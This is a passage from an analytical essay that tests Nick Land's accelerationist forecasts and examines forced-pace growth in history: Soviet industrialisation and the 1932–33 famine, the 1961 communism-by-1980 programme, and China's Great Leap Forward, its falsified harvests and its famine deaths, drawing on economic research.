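Unusually for this literature, Land's mid-1990s essay "Meltdown" gives a list of dates. It places thresholds in history at 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011, followed by an ellipsis. The next line is "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." The first gap between dates is 256 years, and each later gap is half as long, down to a single year. If the halving continues, the remaining gaps of six months, three months and so on add up to one year, so the series ends in 2012.

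Taken literally, that forecast failed. Others in the same essay did better:

| Land's forecast | The position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| "Connectionist" AI, meaning neural networks, would advance explosively and unpredictably, while AI built from hand-written rules would progress step by step | Largely right |
| A boom around China would cost Western countries their privileged position | Right about China's growth, though Western countries remain rich |
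| Europe and America would panic and turn to protectionism | Partly right, above all about American tariffs |
| Western states would suffer political collapse | Wrong so far |
| Molecular machines would dissolve the boundary between nature and technology | Wrong so far |

The forecast about neural networks deserves credit because few people in the mid-1990s expected them to dominate AI. China's growth was a safer guess, since its economy had already been expanding fast for over a decade.

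Land's central claim isn't on the list because nobody can test it. In another essay, "Machinic Desire", Land called the history of capitalism "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that assembles itself out of human resources. It is hard to think of an observation that would count against this, since a believer could read automation as the invasion proceeding and government limits on automation as resistance to it. An ordinary economist would also expect companies to automate whenever machines are cheaper than staff. The claim that whatever accelerates society is capital can't be tested either, because it is true by definition.

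Defenders can reasonably say that "Meltdown" is partly fiction and was never meant as a set of forecasts, but then what it got right doesn't count as a forecast either.

### Has recent AI proved Land right?

Many of Land's new readers think he was right. A writer in Spike Art Magazine argues that the American economy increasingly depends on money pouring into AI, and calls Land's line about runaway machines crumbling the social order "an accurate description of the present". Blaze Media, a conservative American outlet, sees people's powerlessness to respond to further disruption as a sign that the accelerationists "were onto something".

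Land expected investment and machine intelligence to reinforce each other, and they do. The Stargate Project, which President Trump announced in January 2025, aims to invest up to $500 billion in AI infrastructure by 2029. But Stargate is also evidence against the idea that no one controls the process. Identifiable companies agreed to it and a government backed it, and both could have decided otherwise. Large profits or the hope of them would explain the spending just as well as Land's theory does.

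Land forecast faster machines but never said that people would benefit from them. Lê calls the original philosophy one of human extinction, and thinks Land valued advanced machines because they would humiliate the human belief that reality revolves around us. Effective accelerationists borrow some of Land's ideas but promise that the machines will work for people. Even if Land was right about neural networks, anyone who cites that as a reason to go faster needs separate evidence that people would benefit.

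### The violent offshoot

Since the 2010s, part of the far right has used the word accelerationism for its own strategy of provoking a crisis. Its followers believe that attacks will set off a racial conflict that brings down the state, and that a white state will replace it. Lê traces this belief to an American group of the 1980s. In March 2019, a follower murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Neither a race war nor a collapse followed. Within a month, New Zealand's parliament voted 119 to 1 to ban most semi-automatic weapons, and the government won re-election the next year.

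Research on terrorism gives little reason to expect a different result. The political scientist Max Abrahms (2006) examined 28 groups with a combined 42 political aims and found that they had achieved 7 per cent of those aims. Groups that mainly attacked civilians did worst. Critics think this is too pessimistic. Robert Pape (2003) had linked 6 of 11 completed suicide campaigns to significant concessions, and Eric Gould and Esteban Klor (2010) found that attacks in Israel made nearby residents more willing to give up territory, although the effect reversed beyond a certain level of violence. The disagreement is mostly about limited demands, such as a withdrawal of troops, which a functioning government can grant to an organised opponent. The far-right attackers want the government to disappear, and they have no organisation that could replace it.

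## Soviet crash industrialisation and the promise of communism by 1980

On 4 February 1931 Joseph Stalin told a conference of Soviet factory managers that their country was 50 to 100 years behind the advanced economies and had to close the gap in ten years. "Either we do it, or we shall go under," he said. Unlike the German Communists, who were counting on a slump to bring them to power, Stalin already controlled a state and could use it to set the pace of change.

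In *The Tasks of Business Executives*, the printed version of a 1931 speech, Stalin's main reason for industrialising quickly was military. He argued that Mongol khans, Swedish lords, and British and French capitalists had all beaten Russia because it was backward, and that slowing down would invite another defeat.

Stalin also said in the speech that managers had promised at the start of 1930 to raise industrial output by 31 or 32 per cent that year, but had achieved 25. Because output had grown by 31 per cent in March and April, he concluded that the managers had enough resources and had used them badly, not that the target was too high. The conference promised an increase of 45 per cent for 1931. Official statistics later put the actual increase at about 20 per cent.

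### Grain for machines

The Soviet government adopted the First Five-Year Plan in the spring of 1929 to cover October 1928 to September 1933. According to Encyclopedia.com's *Five-Year Plan*, the planners aimed to double national income and treble investment while raising consumption per head by two thirds. Under the plan, people would eat and dress better while the country built its steelworks.

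Since 1921, under the New Economic Policy (NEP), peasants had farmed their own plots, paid a tax and chosen what to sell. If the state offered too little for grain, they fed it to their animals or grew something else. This limited the speed of industrialisation, because the state needed grain to feed the workers building new steelworks and to export to help pay for foreign machinery.

Collectivisation took that choice away. From late 1929 officials forced families to pool their land and animals in collective farms, and deported some two million people they classed as kulaks, or rich peasants. Each farm had to sell a quota of grain to the state, at a low price the state set, before its members could share the rest. The government resold most of this grain in the cities for far more than it had paid, and used the difference to finance investment. It exported some of the remainder to buy machinery.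 Poverty on the farms also drove people into the towns, where the new factories needed workers. China's leaders later copied much of this system.

Nikolai Bukharin, one of the party's leading thinkers, wanted to keep the NEP and industrialise more slowly, at a pace limited by how much peasants were willing to sell. Alexei Rykov, the head of the government, criticised most of the plan's targets in *Pravda* in April 1929, as Moshe Lewin noted in *The Disappearance of Planning in the Plan* (1973). By the end of 1930 Stalin had removed both from the leadership.

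### Targets that rose as the results fell short

Soviet planners drew up two versions of the First Five-Year Plan. Investment would rise by 151 per cent over five years in the cautious version and by 228 per cent in the one they called optimal. The party chose the optimal version. It assumed, among other things, generous foreign credits and five years without even a moderately serious crop failure, according to a planning text translated in *Foundations of Soviet Strategy for Economic Growth*. Holland Hunter (1973), in *The Overambitious First Soviet Five-Year Plan*, tested whether the targets were consistent with one another and found that the country could not have met them all, even without the later disasters in farming.

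The government then raised them. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Year of Great Change* gives the changing targets for coal, and contemporary reports and Soviet statistics fill in the figures for iron and steel. All are in millions of tons a year:

| | Output in 1927–28 | Original target for 1932–33 | Raised target | Output in 1932 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 35 | 75 | 95–105 | 64 |
| Pig iron | 3.3 | 10 | 17 | 6.2 |
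| Steel | 4.2 | 10.4 | 19.5 | 5.9 |

Output also fell short of the annual plans. In 1931 the furnaces produced 4.9 million tons of pig iron instead of the planned 7.9 million (Trotsky 1932). Time (1933) reported 17,000 tons a day against a planned 25,000. Stalin nevertheless announced in January 1933 that the country had essentially completed the five-year plan nine months early. Steel output didn't pass the plan's original target until 1935, and it was still below the raised target when Germany invaded in 1941.

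Soviet industry missed its impossible targets but still grew very fast. Coal output rose by more than 80 per cent in under five years, and pig iron nearly doubled, while the capitalist economies were shrinking. In farming, the planners had wanted the grain harvest to rise from about 73 million tons to 106 million, but even the exaggerated official figure for 1932 was only 70 million. Many peasants had slaughtered their animals rather than hand them over, and the number of cattle roughly halved between 1928 and 1933.

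### The famine of 1932–33

Estimates of how many people starved range widely, from 5 million to 10.8 million, because officials failed to register many of the deaths. Between 2.6 and 3.9 million people died in Ukraine and another 1 to 1.5 million in Kazakhstan, where most of the dead were Kazakhs.

*The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* (Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, 2024) traces how the famine developed. The 1931 harvest was poor, and news of starvation reached Moscow, but the government did not lower procurement. Peasants left with too little food ate their seed grain, so they had less to sow for 1932. That year Stalin reduced the quotas but insisted that officials collect the reduced amounts in full. Officials seized other food from villages that fell short, and in January 1933 Moscow closed the borders of Ukraine and the North Caucasus to stop hungry peasants from leaving.

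To find out how much food there had been, Markevich and colleagues corrected the official harvest figures with a secret report that planners had written for the top leadership. Their figures for Ukraine, in millions of tons, show the state taking a growing share of a shrinking crop:

| Harvest year | Grain produced | Grain the state took | State's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 23.2 | 7.7 | 33% |
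| 1931 | 16.8 | 7.3 | 43% |
| 1932 | 9.1 | 4.2 | 46% |

After the 1932 harvest, rural Ukrainians had about half a kilogram of grain per person per day, including seed, but needed nearly 0.8 kilograms. If the state had taken nothing, they would have had a full kilogram. Ukraine could have fed its own cities and still had just enough for everyone. The rest of the Soviet Union also had about a kilogram per person without any Ukrainian grain.

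Historians disagree about why Ukraine suffered so badly. R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft argued that it was a farming region hit by bad weather, and that the government had no particular hostility to Ukrainians. Others, including Robert Conquest and Anne Applebaum, argue that Stalin deliberately used the famine against Ukrainians, although nobody has found an order from him to starve Ukraine.

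Markevich and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing 19 provinces of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus. Provinces that grew less grain per head did not have more deaths, as they should have if a bad harvest had been the main cause. Among provinces that grew the same amount per head, those with a larger share of ethnic Ukrainians had higher death rates. A province populated entirely by Ukrainians would have had 51 more deaths per 1,000 people than one with no Ukrainians. The state also took more grain from provinces with a larger share of Ukrainians than from equally productive provinces with a smaller share, which accounts for about half of the difference in death rates. If Ukrainians had died at the same rate as everyone else, famine deaths across the three republics would have been 77 per cent lower.

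Nobody recorded famine deaths by ethnicity, so these results depend on comparing places, and 19 provinces is a small sample. But the same pattern appears among much smaller districts and among Ukrainians living outside Ukraine, so it is unlikely to be an accident of geography. Broadstreet's *Stalin's Famine* summarises separate work by Naumenko, who finds that weather doesn't explain the drop in Ukraine's harvest and that districts with more collective farms had more deaths.

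Haste alone therefore doesn't explain the death toll. A government without the hostility to Ukrainians could have pursued the same plan and let far fewer people starve. But the plan created the urgent demand for grain, and collectivisation gave officials the means to take it. Moscow knew that people were starving, so a lack of information doesn't explain the deaths either. In May 1933, with deaths near their peak, Stalin wrote to the novelist Mikhail Sholokhov that the peasants were waging a "silent war" against the state.

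### Did the speed pay?

*Was Stalin necessary for Russia's economic development?* (Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues, 2012) reports that between 1928 and 1940 Soviet output per head rose by 80 per cent, electricity output grew ninefold and the production of machine tools grew twentyfold. Economists agree that this growth was fast but disagree about how much of it would have happened anyway.

The economic historian Robert Allen made the best-known modern case for the plans in *Farm to Factory* (2003), and summarised it in *A Reassessment of the Soviet Industrial Revolution*. Allen built a model of the Soviet economy with about fifty equations, then changed one policy at a time to see how large the economy would have been in 1939. The results are in billions of rubles at 1937 prices, and the economy started from 201 billion in 1928:

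| Simulated economy | Output in 1939 |
|---|---|
| Private farms, firms that hire only when it pays, little investment in heavy industry | 241 |
| The same, with much more investment in heavy industry | 290 |
| The same, with factories hiring to meet output targets even at a loss | 348 |
| The same, with collective farms | 365 |
| Actual output | 345 |

Hiring at a loss helped because the villages had more people than work. A peasant who added almost nothing to the harvest could add something in a factory, even if what he added was worth less than his wage.

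Collectivisation, the policy behind the famine, added only about 5 per cent to output, and even that gain depended on very heavy investment. At the lowest level of investment Allen tried, output was 270 billion rubles with collective farms and 285 billion without them. Allen concludes that the plans worked and that the Soviet Union could have had nearly all the growth while keeping the NEP.

Allen also estimates that consumption per head rose by about a quarter between 1928 and the late 1930s, well short of the two-thirds rise promised by 1933. Wages fell in most urban jobs, but millions of people moved from villages to towns, where even a poor worker consumed more than a peasant. But Davies and colleagues think Allen overstated how much food was available, and household surveys from the time suggest that people ate less. The NEP result is also uncertain, because Allen assumes that peasant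 farms would have kept increasing their output steadily.

Cheremukhin and colleagues instead modelled an economy with a farm sector and an industrial sector, in which obstacles keep labour and capital from moving to where they would produce the most. For example, if factory workers earn far more than farm workers but few peasants move to town, something must be holding them back. The economists measured these obstacles in tsarist Russia from 1885 to 1913 and asked how the economy would have developed if the obstacles had persisted.

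*The Industrialization and Economic Development of Russia*, published in 2017, found that Stalin's economy did no better than it would have if the tsarist trend had continued. The paper attributes the slow industrialisation before the First World War to monopolies and barriers to new firms. Stalin's government removed those obstacles and moved huge numbers of people from farms into industry, where they produced more. But farms and factories each became less productive than they would have been on the tsarist trend, and these losses cancelled out the gains. An economy that reduced its obstacles and improved its productivity as Japan did between the wars would have been well ahead of Stalin's.

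Whether Soviet industrialisation left people better off depends on how Russia would have developed without the revolution. Allen thinks the tsarist boom rested on high wheat prices, which collapsed between the wars, and that Russia would probably have ended up more like Latin America or India. A study by Ivan Korolev gives this some support. It uses Russia's earlier relationship with other economies to predict how the country would have done without the revolution. It mostly finds that Russia would have been poorer in the 1930s than the Soviet Union was, though the results change with the assumptions.

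Continuing the NEP is a more realistic alternative, since it was the policy Stalin abandoned. According to Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich (2024), in *New Russian Economic History*, its prospects depend on productivity. If productivity had grown by 0.5 per cent a year, as under the tsars, Stalin's economy would have overtaken the NEP economy by the end of the 1930s, though people would still have been better off under the NEP. With growth of 2 per cent a year, as in Japan, the NEP economy would have been far ahead. (Sergei Guriev is also one of the economists behind the tsarist comparison.)

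In a 2013 working paper, Cheremukhin's group estimated that, compared with the tsarist trend, Stalin's policies caused people a loss equivalent to 24 per cent of their consumption between 1928 and 1940, and a gain of 16 per cent in later years. Someone who lived through both periods would have been about as well off as under the tsarist trend, leaving aside the risk of starvation or arrest.

### The argument from the war

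Germany invaded on 22 June 1941, ten years and four months after Stalin's speech. Stalin's defenders take this as proof that the pace was justified, arguing that a slower programme would have left the Soviet Union without the tanks it needed.

Neither group of economists tested that claim. The comparison with the tsarist trend stops in 1940, and Allen's simulation of Soviet growth up to 1989 leaves out the war. Their results still bear on it. Even with the same total output, a market economy would probably have made less steel and more clothing, and so fewer weapons. Allen's model, however, allows for just as much investment in heavy industry without collective farms.

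Some of the early building helped in the war against Germany. In the 1931 speech Stalin mentioned a struggle over whether to create a second coal and steel region in the east. The government built it in the Urals and western Siberia, where German troops never reached it. In 1942 Soviet factories made more than 24,000 tanks, over twice as many as Germany.

But collectivisation also roughly halved the number of horses, which both the army and the farms relied on. In 1937 and 1938 the secret police executed about 765,000 people, including many senior officers. Hitler was not yet in power when Stalin gave the speech, and the Comintern's campaign against the Social Democrats, which Stalin backed, weakened the opposition to Hitler. The war is a good argument for having built heavy industry early and far from the border, but a poor one for taking grain from starving villages.

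### The programme of 1961

Growth resumed after the war, and in October 1961 the Communist Party, now under Nikita Khrushchev, adopted a new programme. It promised that the Soviet Union would pass the United States in output per head by 1970. By 1980 the country would have built communism "in the main", meaning that goods would be abundant enough to begin distributing them according to need. Housing, public transport and midday meals would be free. The programme ended with the pledge that "the present generation of Soviet people shall live in communism".

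The first promise was never achievable. The economist Angus Maddison estimated that Soviet output per head was about a third of the American level in 1960. To catch up in nine years, it would have had to grow by about 13 per cent a year, even if American output per head had not grown at all. Zhuravskaya and colleagues estimate that it grew by 3.4 per cent a year in the 1950s.

Official statistics made the promise of communism by 1980 look less absurd, because they exaggerated both the size of the Soviet economy and its growth. A planner who believed that Soviet output per head was half the American level and growing by 10 per cent a year, against 2 per cent in the United States, would expect the Soviet Union to catch up in a little over nine years if both rates held.

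Output per head grew at about the same rate in the Soviet Union as in the United States until the early 1970s, then grew more slowly. In 1980 it was still about a third of the American level. The party had planned for 250 million tons of steel that year, but the mills produced 148 million. Rents were very low by then, but housing was not free, and families still queued for meat.

Many people did live much better than in 1961. Tens of millions had moved into new flats, and height, a rough guide to childhood nutrition, had risen quickly in the first decades after the war. But that progress stalled in the 1970s, and men's life expectancy had been falling since the late 1960s. Finland, part of the Russian Empire until 1917, and Japan, which was about as poor as Russia in the 1860s, caught up with the richest countries without central planning.

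Khrushchev lost power in 1964. The leaders who followed spoke of "developed socialism", a stage that could last indefinitely, but the party did not adopt a programme without the dates until 1986.

### Why the growth slowed

Soviet growth had come more from adding workers and machines than from getting more out of each one. A country with 100 workers and 50 machines, each of which needs one worker, can double its output in five years by adding 10 machines a year. After that, every worker has a machine and any new ones will stand idle, so a forecast that assumes output will double again in the next five years will be wrong.

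Allen explains the Soviet slowdown in much the same way. In the 1930s the country had enough underemployed peasants to staff every new factory. By the 1960s few were left, and nearly all women of working age already had jobs. The share of unfilled jobs on factories' main shift rose from 1 per cent in 1960 to 12 per cent in 1985. Growth in output per head fell to 0.7 per cent a year in the 1980s.

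Allen doesn't think stagnation was inevitable. A government can respond to a shortage of workers by closing old plants and moving their staff to better ones. Soviet planners instead spent heavily on re-equipping the old plants and on extracting oil and minerals in Siberia. The arms race also took scientists away from civilian industry. About half of the slowdown came from weaker productivity growth, which the shortage of workers alone doesn't explain.

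Central planning let the Soviet leadership shift the whole economy quickly towards steel and machinery in the 1930s, but by the 1970s it led the whole economy to repeat the same investment mistakes. Allen argues that under a market system, no single person has to solve every new problem.

### The same mistake in American textbooks

Soviet leaders had political reasons to believe that fast growth would last, but some American economists without those reasons made similar forecasts. In *Soviet Growth and American Textbooks* (2011), David Levy and Sandra Peart traced the treatment of Soviet growth through successive editions of Paul Samuelson's *Economics*, the best-selling introductory textbook of its time. In the 1961 edition, Samuelson suggested that Soviet national income might overtake America's as early as 1984, or more probably by 1997. This was a weaker claim than the party's, because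 it concerned total income rather than income per person, and the Soviet Union had more people.

The gap didn't close as predicted, but Samuelson kept the forecast and moved the dates. The 1980 edition gave 2002 and 2012, but the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

Levy and Peart think part of the problem was a simple diagram in which a country divides its resources between consumption and investment, and grows faster if it invests more. The diagram assumes that the country uses all its resources efficiently. Under that assumption, high Soviet investment was a reason to expect the Soviet Union to catch up, and students could not see from the diagram that much of the investment might be wasted.

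## China's Great Leap Forward

In November 1957, Mao Zedong, the leader of Communist China, was in Moscow when Khrushchev said that the Soviet Union would overtake the United States within fifteen years. Mao answered that China would overtake Britain in the same time. ChinaFile's *Mao Wished He Could Upend the World Order. Does Xi?* reports that Mao judged industrial power by steel, and Britain was then making about 22 million tons a year, compared with China's 5.35 million.

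The fifteen-year goal was ambitious but not absurd. With growth of 10 per cent a year, Chinese output would have reached about 22 million tons in 1972. The Association for Asian Studies reports that under the first five-year plan, between 1953 and 1957, China's industrial output grew by nearly 19 per cent a year and its farm output by almost 4 per cent. Life expectancy was 20 years longer in 1957 than in 1949, partly because decades of war had ended.

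The deadlines then shrank. On 1 January 1958 the party newspaper, *People's Daily*, called on China to catch up with Britain in fifteen years and the United States in twenty to thirty. By June, Mao (1958) was telling military leaders in *Address by Mao Zedong to the Enlarged Meeting* that China could make 60 million tons of steel a year within five years, more than Britain, Germany, France or Italy. He said China would pass the Soviet Union in seven years, and "in ten years we will certainly overtake the United States." Mao also projected 100 million tons by 1962. In August, with a third of the year left, the leadership set the 1958 steel target at 10.7 million tons, double the previous year's output.

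Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, who were in charge of economic planning, had argued with Mao in 1956 for a slower pace. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes how Mao attacked them at a series of party meetings in early 1958 until they confessed to excessive caution. Several cautious provincial leaders lost their posts, and Mao promoted enthusiasts. In 1957, the party had branded at least half a million people "rightists", which ended their careers and sent many to labour camps. By the summer of 1958, officials knew that optimistic reports were safer to send.

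### Communes and backyard furnaces

The plan depended on farming. As in the Soviet Union, most people were peasants, and the state needed grain to feed factory workers and pay for imported machinery. Mao's government believed that large collective farms would grow so much more than family plots that millions of peasants could leave the land without reducing the harvest.

In 1958 officials merged the farm cooperatives into about 26,500 people's communes of some 5,500 households each. Each commune ran the farms, workshops, schools and clinics in its area. Members ate free meals in communal kitchens and left small children in nurseries so that women could work alongside men. Because the commune controlled everyone's labour, its leaders could send people wherever the party wanted them.

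An, Li and Yang (2001) report in *China's Great Leap* that the farm workforce shrank by 38 million between 1957 and 1958. The government recruited 16.4 million villagers to the cities and put others to work digging irrigation works or making iron. A former commune official in Henan province remembered 1958 as "a year of bumper crops without a bumper harvest", because in some places nobody was left to bring the grain in.

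Peasants built the furnaces out of mud and brick and fed them with wood and coal. When wood ran short, they burned doors, furniture and even coffins. Few villages had any ore, so people melted down woks, tools and window frames, and children searched the ground for nails. Nobody had taught the villagers to make steel, and officials dismissed technical skill as bourgeois. The government later admitted that the iron was fit only for "rural requirements". Much of it was useless even for that, and working tools had been melted down into scrap.

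The government announced that it had beaten its 1958 steel target, then conceded that about 3 million of the 11 million tons were unusable. Output from proper steelworks grew, and total steel production more than tripled between 1957 and 1960. But production collapsed in 1961, and China made less than 7 million tons in 1962, the year Mao had expected it to make 100 million. China's output first overtook Britain's in the mid-1970s, a few years after the original deadline, and didn't reach 60 million tons a year until 1989.

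### How a false harvest became a real quota

On 8 June 1958 a commune in Henan claimed a wheat yield equal to about 15 tons a hectare, which would be an excellent crop today. Other places competed to beat it, and people called the records "sputniks", after the Soviet satellite. By September Guangdong was claiming about 450 tons of rice a hectare, more than 60 times what Chinese rice fields now average.

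Whole provinces exaggerated too. Fan and colleagues list the 1958 grain harvests that 22 provinces reported to Beijing beside later corrected figures, and all 22 had reported too much. Five of them, in millions of tons:

| Province | Reported | Actual | Reported as a multiple of actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shandong | 50.0 | 12.3 | 4.1 |
| Henan | 35.1 | 12.7 | 2.8 |
| Sichuan | 45.0 | 22.5 | 2.0 |
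| Hunan | 45.0 | 24.6 | 1.8 |
| Jilin | 6.0 | 5.3 | 1.1 |

The exaggeration was dangerous because of how the state collected grain. Since 1953 it had been the only legal buyer, and it usually took nearly 30 per cent of the harvest, though it sold some of this back to villages short of food. From 1955 to 1957 officials kept each area's quota fixed, based on the normal yield of its land. In 1958 they began to base quotas on estimates of the coming harvest, just as those estimates were becoming unrealistic.

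Suppose a commune of 25,000 people harvests 10,000 tons of grain and owes the state 30 per cent of the harvest it reports. If its leaders report the truth, they hand over 3,000 tons and keep 7,000, or 280 kilograms a person. If they report 20,000 tons, they owe 6,000, which is 60 per cent of the real harvest. That leaves 160 kilograms a person, some of which has to be saved for seed. If the next harvest is 15 per cent smaller and the leaders report 20,000 tons again, that leaves 100 kilograms a person.

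Officials in Guangshan county, Henan, reported a grain harvest of 239,280 tons when the real figure was 88,392. They set the levy at 75,500 tons, which was 32 per cent of the reported harvest but 85 per cent of the real one. When they could collect only 62,500 tons, they accused peasants of hiding the rest and began a brutal campaign to find it.

Beijing had few ways to check local production reports. The government had closed the private grain markets, so officials could not detect shortages from rising prices. Local leaders controlled the local statistical offices. Xue Muqiao, the head of the national statistics bureau, advised provincial directors to report whatever pleased their superiors and to keep the real figures in case Beijing asked for them later. When Mao toured the countryside, villagers transplanted crops from other fields to the roadside so that yields would look enormous.

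The leaders knew that officials exaggerated harvests, but not by how much. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier responsible for farming, allowed for false reports and still estimated the year's harvest at 425 million tons, or 375 million at worst. The actual harvest was about 200 million tons, barely above the 195 million of 1957.

The government believed it had a surplus, so it cut the area sown with grain by more than 13 per cent between 1957 and 1959 and doubled grain exports. *People's Daily* discussed what to do with the extra food, and communal kitchens threw away leftovers. State procurement rose from 46 million tons in 1957 to 64 million in 1959, even though the 1959 harvest was 15 per cent smaller than the 1958 harvest. The grain left in the villages fell from 273 kilograms a person in 1957 to 193 in 1959 and 182 in 1960.

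### The Lushan meeting

By the spring of 1959, the government had begun to moderate some of its policies. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, had travelled through Hunan and concluded that production figures were inflated. According to Bevin Alexander's *The Great Famine*, Chen Yun found in Henan that the communes' reports had misled provincial officials.

In July the party's leaders met at Lushan, a mountain resort. Peng gave Mao a private letter in which he praised the Leap's achievements, then warned of exaggeration, waste and fanaticism. He blamed nobody by name and did not mention famine. Mao treated the letter as a personal attack, called in the rest of the leadership and made them choose between him and Peng. They chose Mao, and the party labelled Peng a rightist, removed him as defence minister and put him under house arrest.

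In late August the government publicly lowered its figure for the 1958 harvest from 375 million tons to 250 million. It had just punished Peng for saying, among other things, that the figures were too high.

The timing made Lushan especially harmful. The state collected most of its grain around November, after the autumn harvest, so in July it still had about four months to reduce the quotas. In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (2015), Meng, Qian and Yared name Peng as the only top leader known to have raised the possibility of famine, and think heeding him could have reduced the deaths. Instead, frightened local officials went back to reporting high yields, and procurement in 1959 was the highest of the period. Deaths peaked the following spring, when the villages ran out of food.

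At least a million people died in Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan, between October 1959 and April 1960. Its leaders persecuted peasants who resisted the levy and stopped refugees from leaving, which also kept the news from spreading. Mao learned what had happened there only in October 1960.

### Why the harvests failed

China's official explanation for the famine was "three years of natural calamities". The weather was bad in 1959 and 1960, but the economist Y. Y. Kueh found that similarly bad weather in earlier years had not reduced output as much.

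Li and Yang (2005), in *The Great Leap Forward*, used a single statistical model to compare the causes of the fall in grain output, and attributed 61 per cent of it to the policies of diverting resources from farming and taking too much grain. In an earlier version of the study, An and colleagues used records from 25 provinces between 1954 and 1977 to estimate how each province's harvest varied with its labour, land, animals, machinery, fertiliser and weather, and with how much grain its villagers had kept from the previous harvest.

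Hungry villagers couldn't do a full day's heavy work, so the amount of grain they kept affected the next harvest. A 10 per cent cut in retained grain reduced that harvest by about 4 per cent. If the government took too much grain in 1959, it could therefore damage the 1960 harvest even after officials had noticed the mistake. An and colleagues illustrated this with a simulated planner who expects collective farming to raise productivity by 40 per cent when it lowers it by 5. The planner moves workers into industry and takes more grain from the remaining farmers. A year later the planner learns the truth and sends workers back, but output falls again because the farmers are too weak.

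The shares depend on the model. The earlier version attributed about 80 per cent of the fall to the same two policies, rather than 61, and 16 per cent to the weather. For its weather data, the researchers surveyed local experts decades later, because the official weather index measured crop failures, which bad policy might also have caused. Memories of the famine could have biased the experts' answers too. Still, the weather's share would have to be several times larger to make it the main cause.

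Economists also disagree about how much the communes themselves harmed the harvest. Lin and Yang, in *On the Causes of China's Agricultural Crisis and the Great Leap Famine*, favoured the theory that productivity fell because peasants could no longer leave a collective. Before that, the best workers could threaten to leave if others did not do their share. An and colleagues found little sign of this effect after accounting for hunger and the diversion of labour, but their data begin after collectivisation was under way and so might miss it.

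The government added to the damage by killing sparrows. Mao had heard from farmers that the birds ate grain, and put them on a list of four pests along with rats, flies and mosquitoes. The biologist Zhu Xi warned that sparrows also ate the insects that attacked crops. He pointed out that Frederick the Great of Prussia had tried to exterminate sparrows in 1744, suffered outbreaks of pests and had to import new birds. Mao went ahead, and in 1958 millions of people smashed nests and banged pots to keep sparrows in the air until the birds dropped from exhaustion. Within two years people had killed about two billion sparrows.

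Frank, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Campaigning for Extinction*, measured the sparrow campaign's effect on harvests by comparing counties according to how well their climate and habitat suited sparrows. Counties that had supported more sparrows had more to lose. Before 1958, more and less suitable counties had similar farm output. Afterwards, rice yields fell by 5.3 per cent more, and wheat yields by 8.7 per cent more, for each standard deviation increase in suitability (roughly the gap between a typical county and a fairly good one for sparrows). Sweet potatoes, which grow underground where locusts and planthoppers can't reach them, did better in the more suitable counties, which makes it more likely that insects caused the rice and wheat losses.

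Officials expected counties with many sparrows to have better harvests without the birds and raised their grain quotas, so people there lost food to both poorer harvests and higher quotas. Frank and colleagues attribute almost a fifth of the national fall in crop yields, and nearly two million deaths, to the campaign. These national totals are less certain than the differences between counties because they require an estimate of what would have happened if nobody had killed any sparrows.

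This mistake was easier to admit than the grain figures. In November 1959, a few months after Lushan, the Chinese Academy of Sciences sent Mao a report on what sparrows eat, and by the following March he had replaced sparrows with bedbugs on the list of pests. The scientists were correcting a fact about birds, whereas Peng had questioned Mao's central policy. By then, sparrows had almost disappeared from the country, and yields recovered only gradually.

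### Why productive regions starved

Meng and colleagues found that during the famine, death rates in 19 Chinese provinces were higher where farms grew more food per person. This was not true in other years, and a bad harvest normally kills the most people where food is scarcest. Officials had falsified harvest figures, so the economists also estimated each province's output from its weather, land and rural population. The pattern held with these estimates, and also when they used the 1990 census to see which counties had unusually few survivors born around the time of the famine.

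Their explanation is that the state took a larger share from productive areas and set the amount in advance. Suppose the state plans to leave each villager 200 kilograms of grain. One district expects to grow 400 kilograms per person and owes 200, while a poorer one expects 250 and owes 50. If both harvests are 20 per cent smaller than expected, the richer district grows 320 kilograms per person, hands over 200 and keeps 120. The poorer one grows 200, hands over 50 and keeps 150. The district that grew more food has less to eat, even though nobody lied.

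Meng and colleagues estimate that this rigidity accounts for 32 to 43 per cent of the famine deaths. They also calculate that villages still had an average of 2,329 calories per person per day after procurement in 1959. They estimate that people needed 1,871 for heavy work and normal child growth, and 804 to stay alive. If these figures are right, distributing food more evenly could have prevented mass starvation. Other estimates of the food supply are lower, at about 1,500 calories per person per day for the whole country in 1960, which would have left much less room for error.

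Fan and colleagues argue that Beijing failed to respond in 1959 because it did not know what was happening. They doubt that rigidity was the root cause, because the same system had adjusted after floods in 1954, when the government lowered Hubei province's grain procurement from 1.95 million tons to 1.5 million and sent grain in.

How officials handled grain is indirect evidence of what they knew about the famine. Beijing decided how much grain each province sent to the rest of the country, while provincial officials decided how much to sell back to their own hungry villages. In 1959 and 1960 provincial officials sold more back where the famine was worse, but Beijing did not ask the worst-hit provinces for less until 1961. This suggests that provincial officials knew about the famine some two years before the central government acted on it.

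The evidence that provincial officials knew about the famine is stronger than the evidence that Beijing didn't, because the grain records would show the same pattern if Beijing had known and refused to change course. Fan and colleagues rule out that possibility mainly by arguing that Mao depended on the peasants' support and could not have accepted millions of deaths among them. But Peng and Chen had reported in the spring of 1959 that figures were inflated, and some local reports of grain shortages reached Beijing that year. Beijing told the local officials to find their own solutions, and some months later they replied that the problem was under control. Mao may well not have known how many people were dying, but after Lushan he was largely responsible for his own ignorance.

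The government had food it could have distributed. It exported about 6.9 million tons of grain in 1959 and 1960, enough to give 34 million people 200 kilograms each, and state granaries held another 16.5 million tons in 1960.

### How many people died

Meng and colleagues cite estimates of 16.5 million, 30 million and 45 million deaths. The Association for Asian Studies gives a range of 23 to 55 million and calls 30 million the most common figure.

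Estimates of the famine's death toll vary widely because nobody counted the victims at the time. Local officials had reasons to hide deaths, and families sometimes concealed a body to keep collecting the dead person's ration. Demographers therefore estimate total deaths and subtract the number expected in normal years. Both figures are uncertain. China had about 650 million people, so changing the assumed normal death rate by 1 per 1,000 changes the result by about 2 million over three years. Some researchers also include deaths in 1958 and 1962, or victims of beatings and forced labour.

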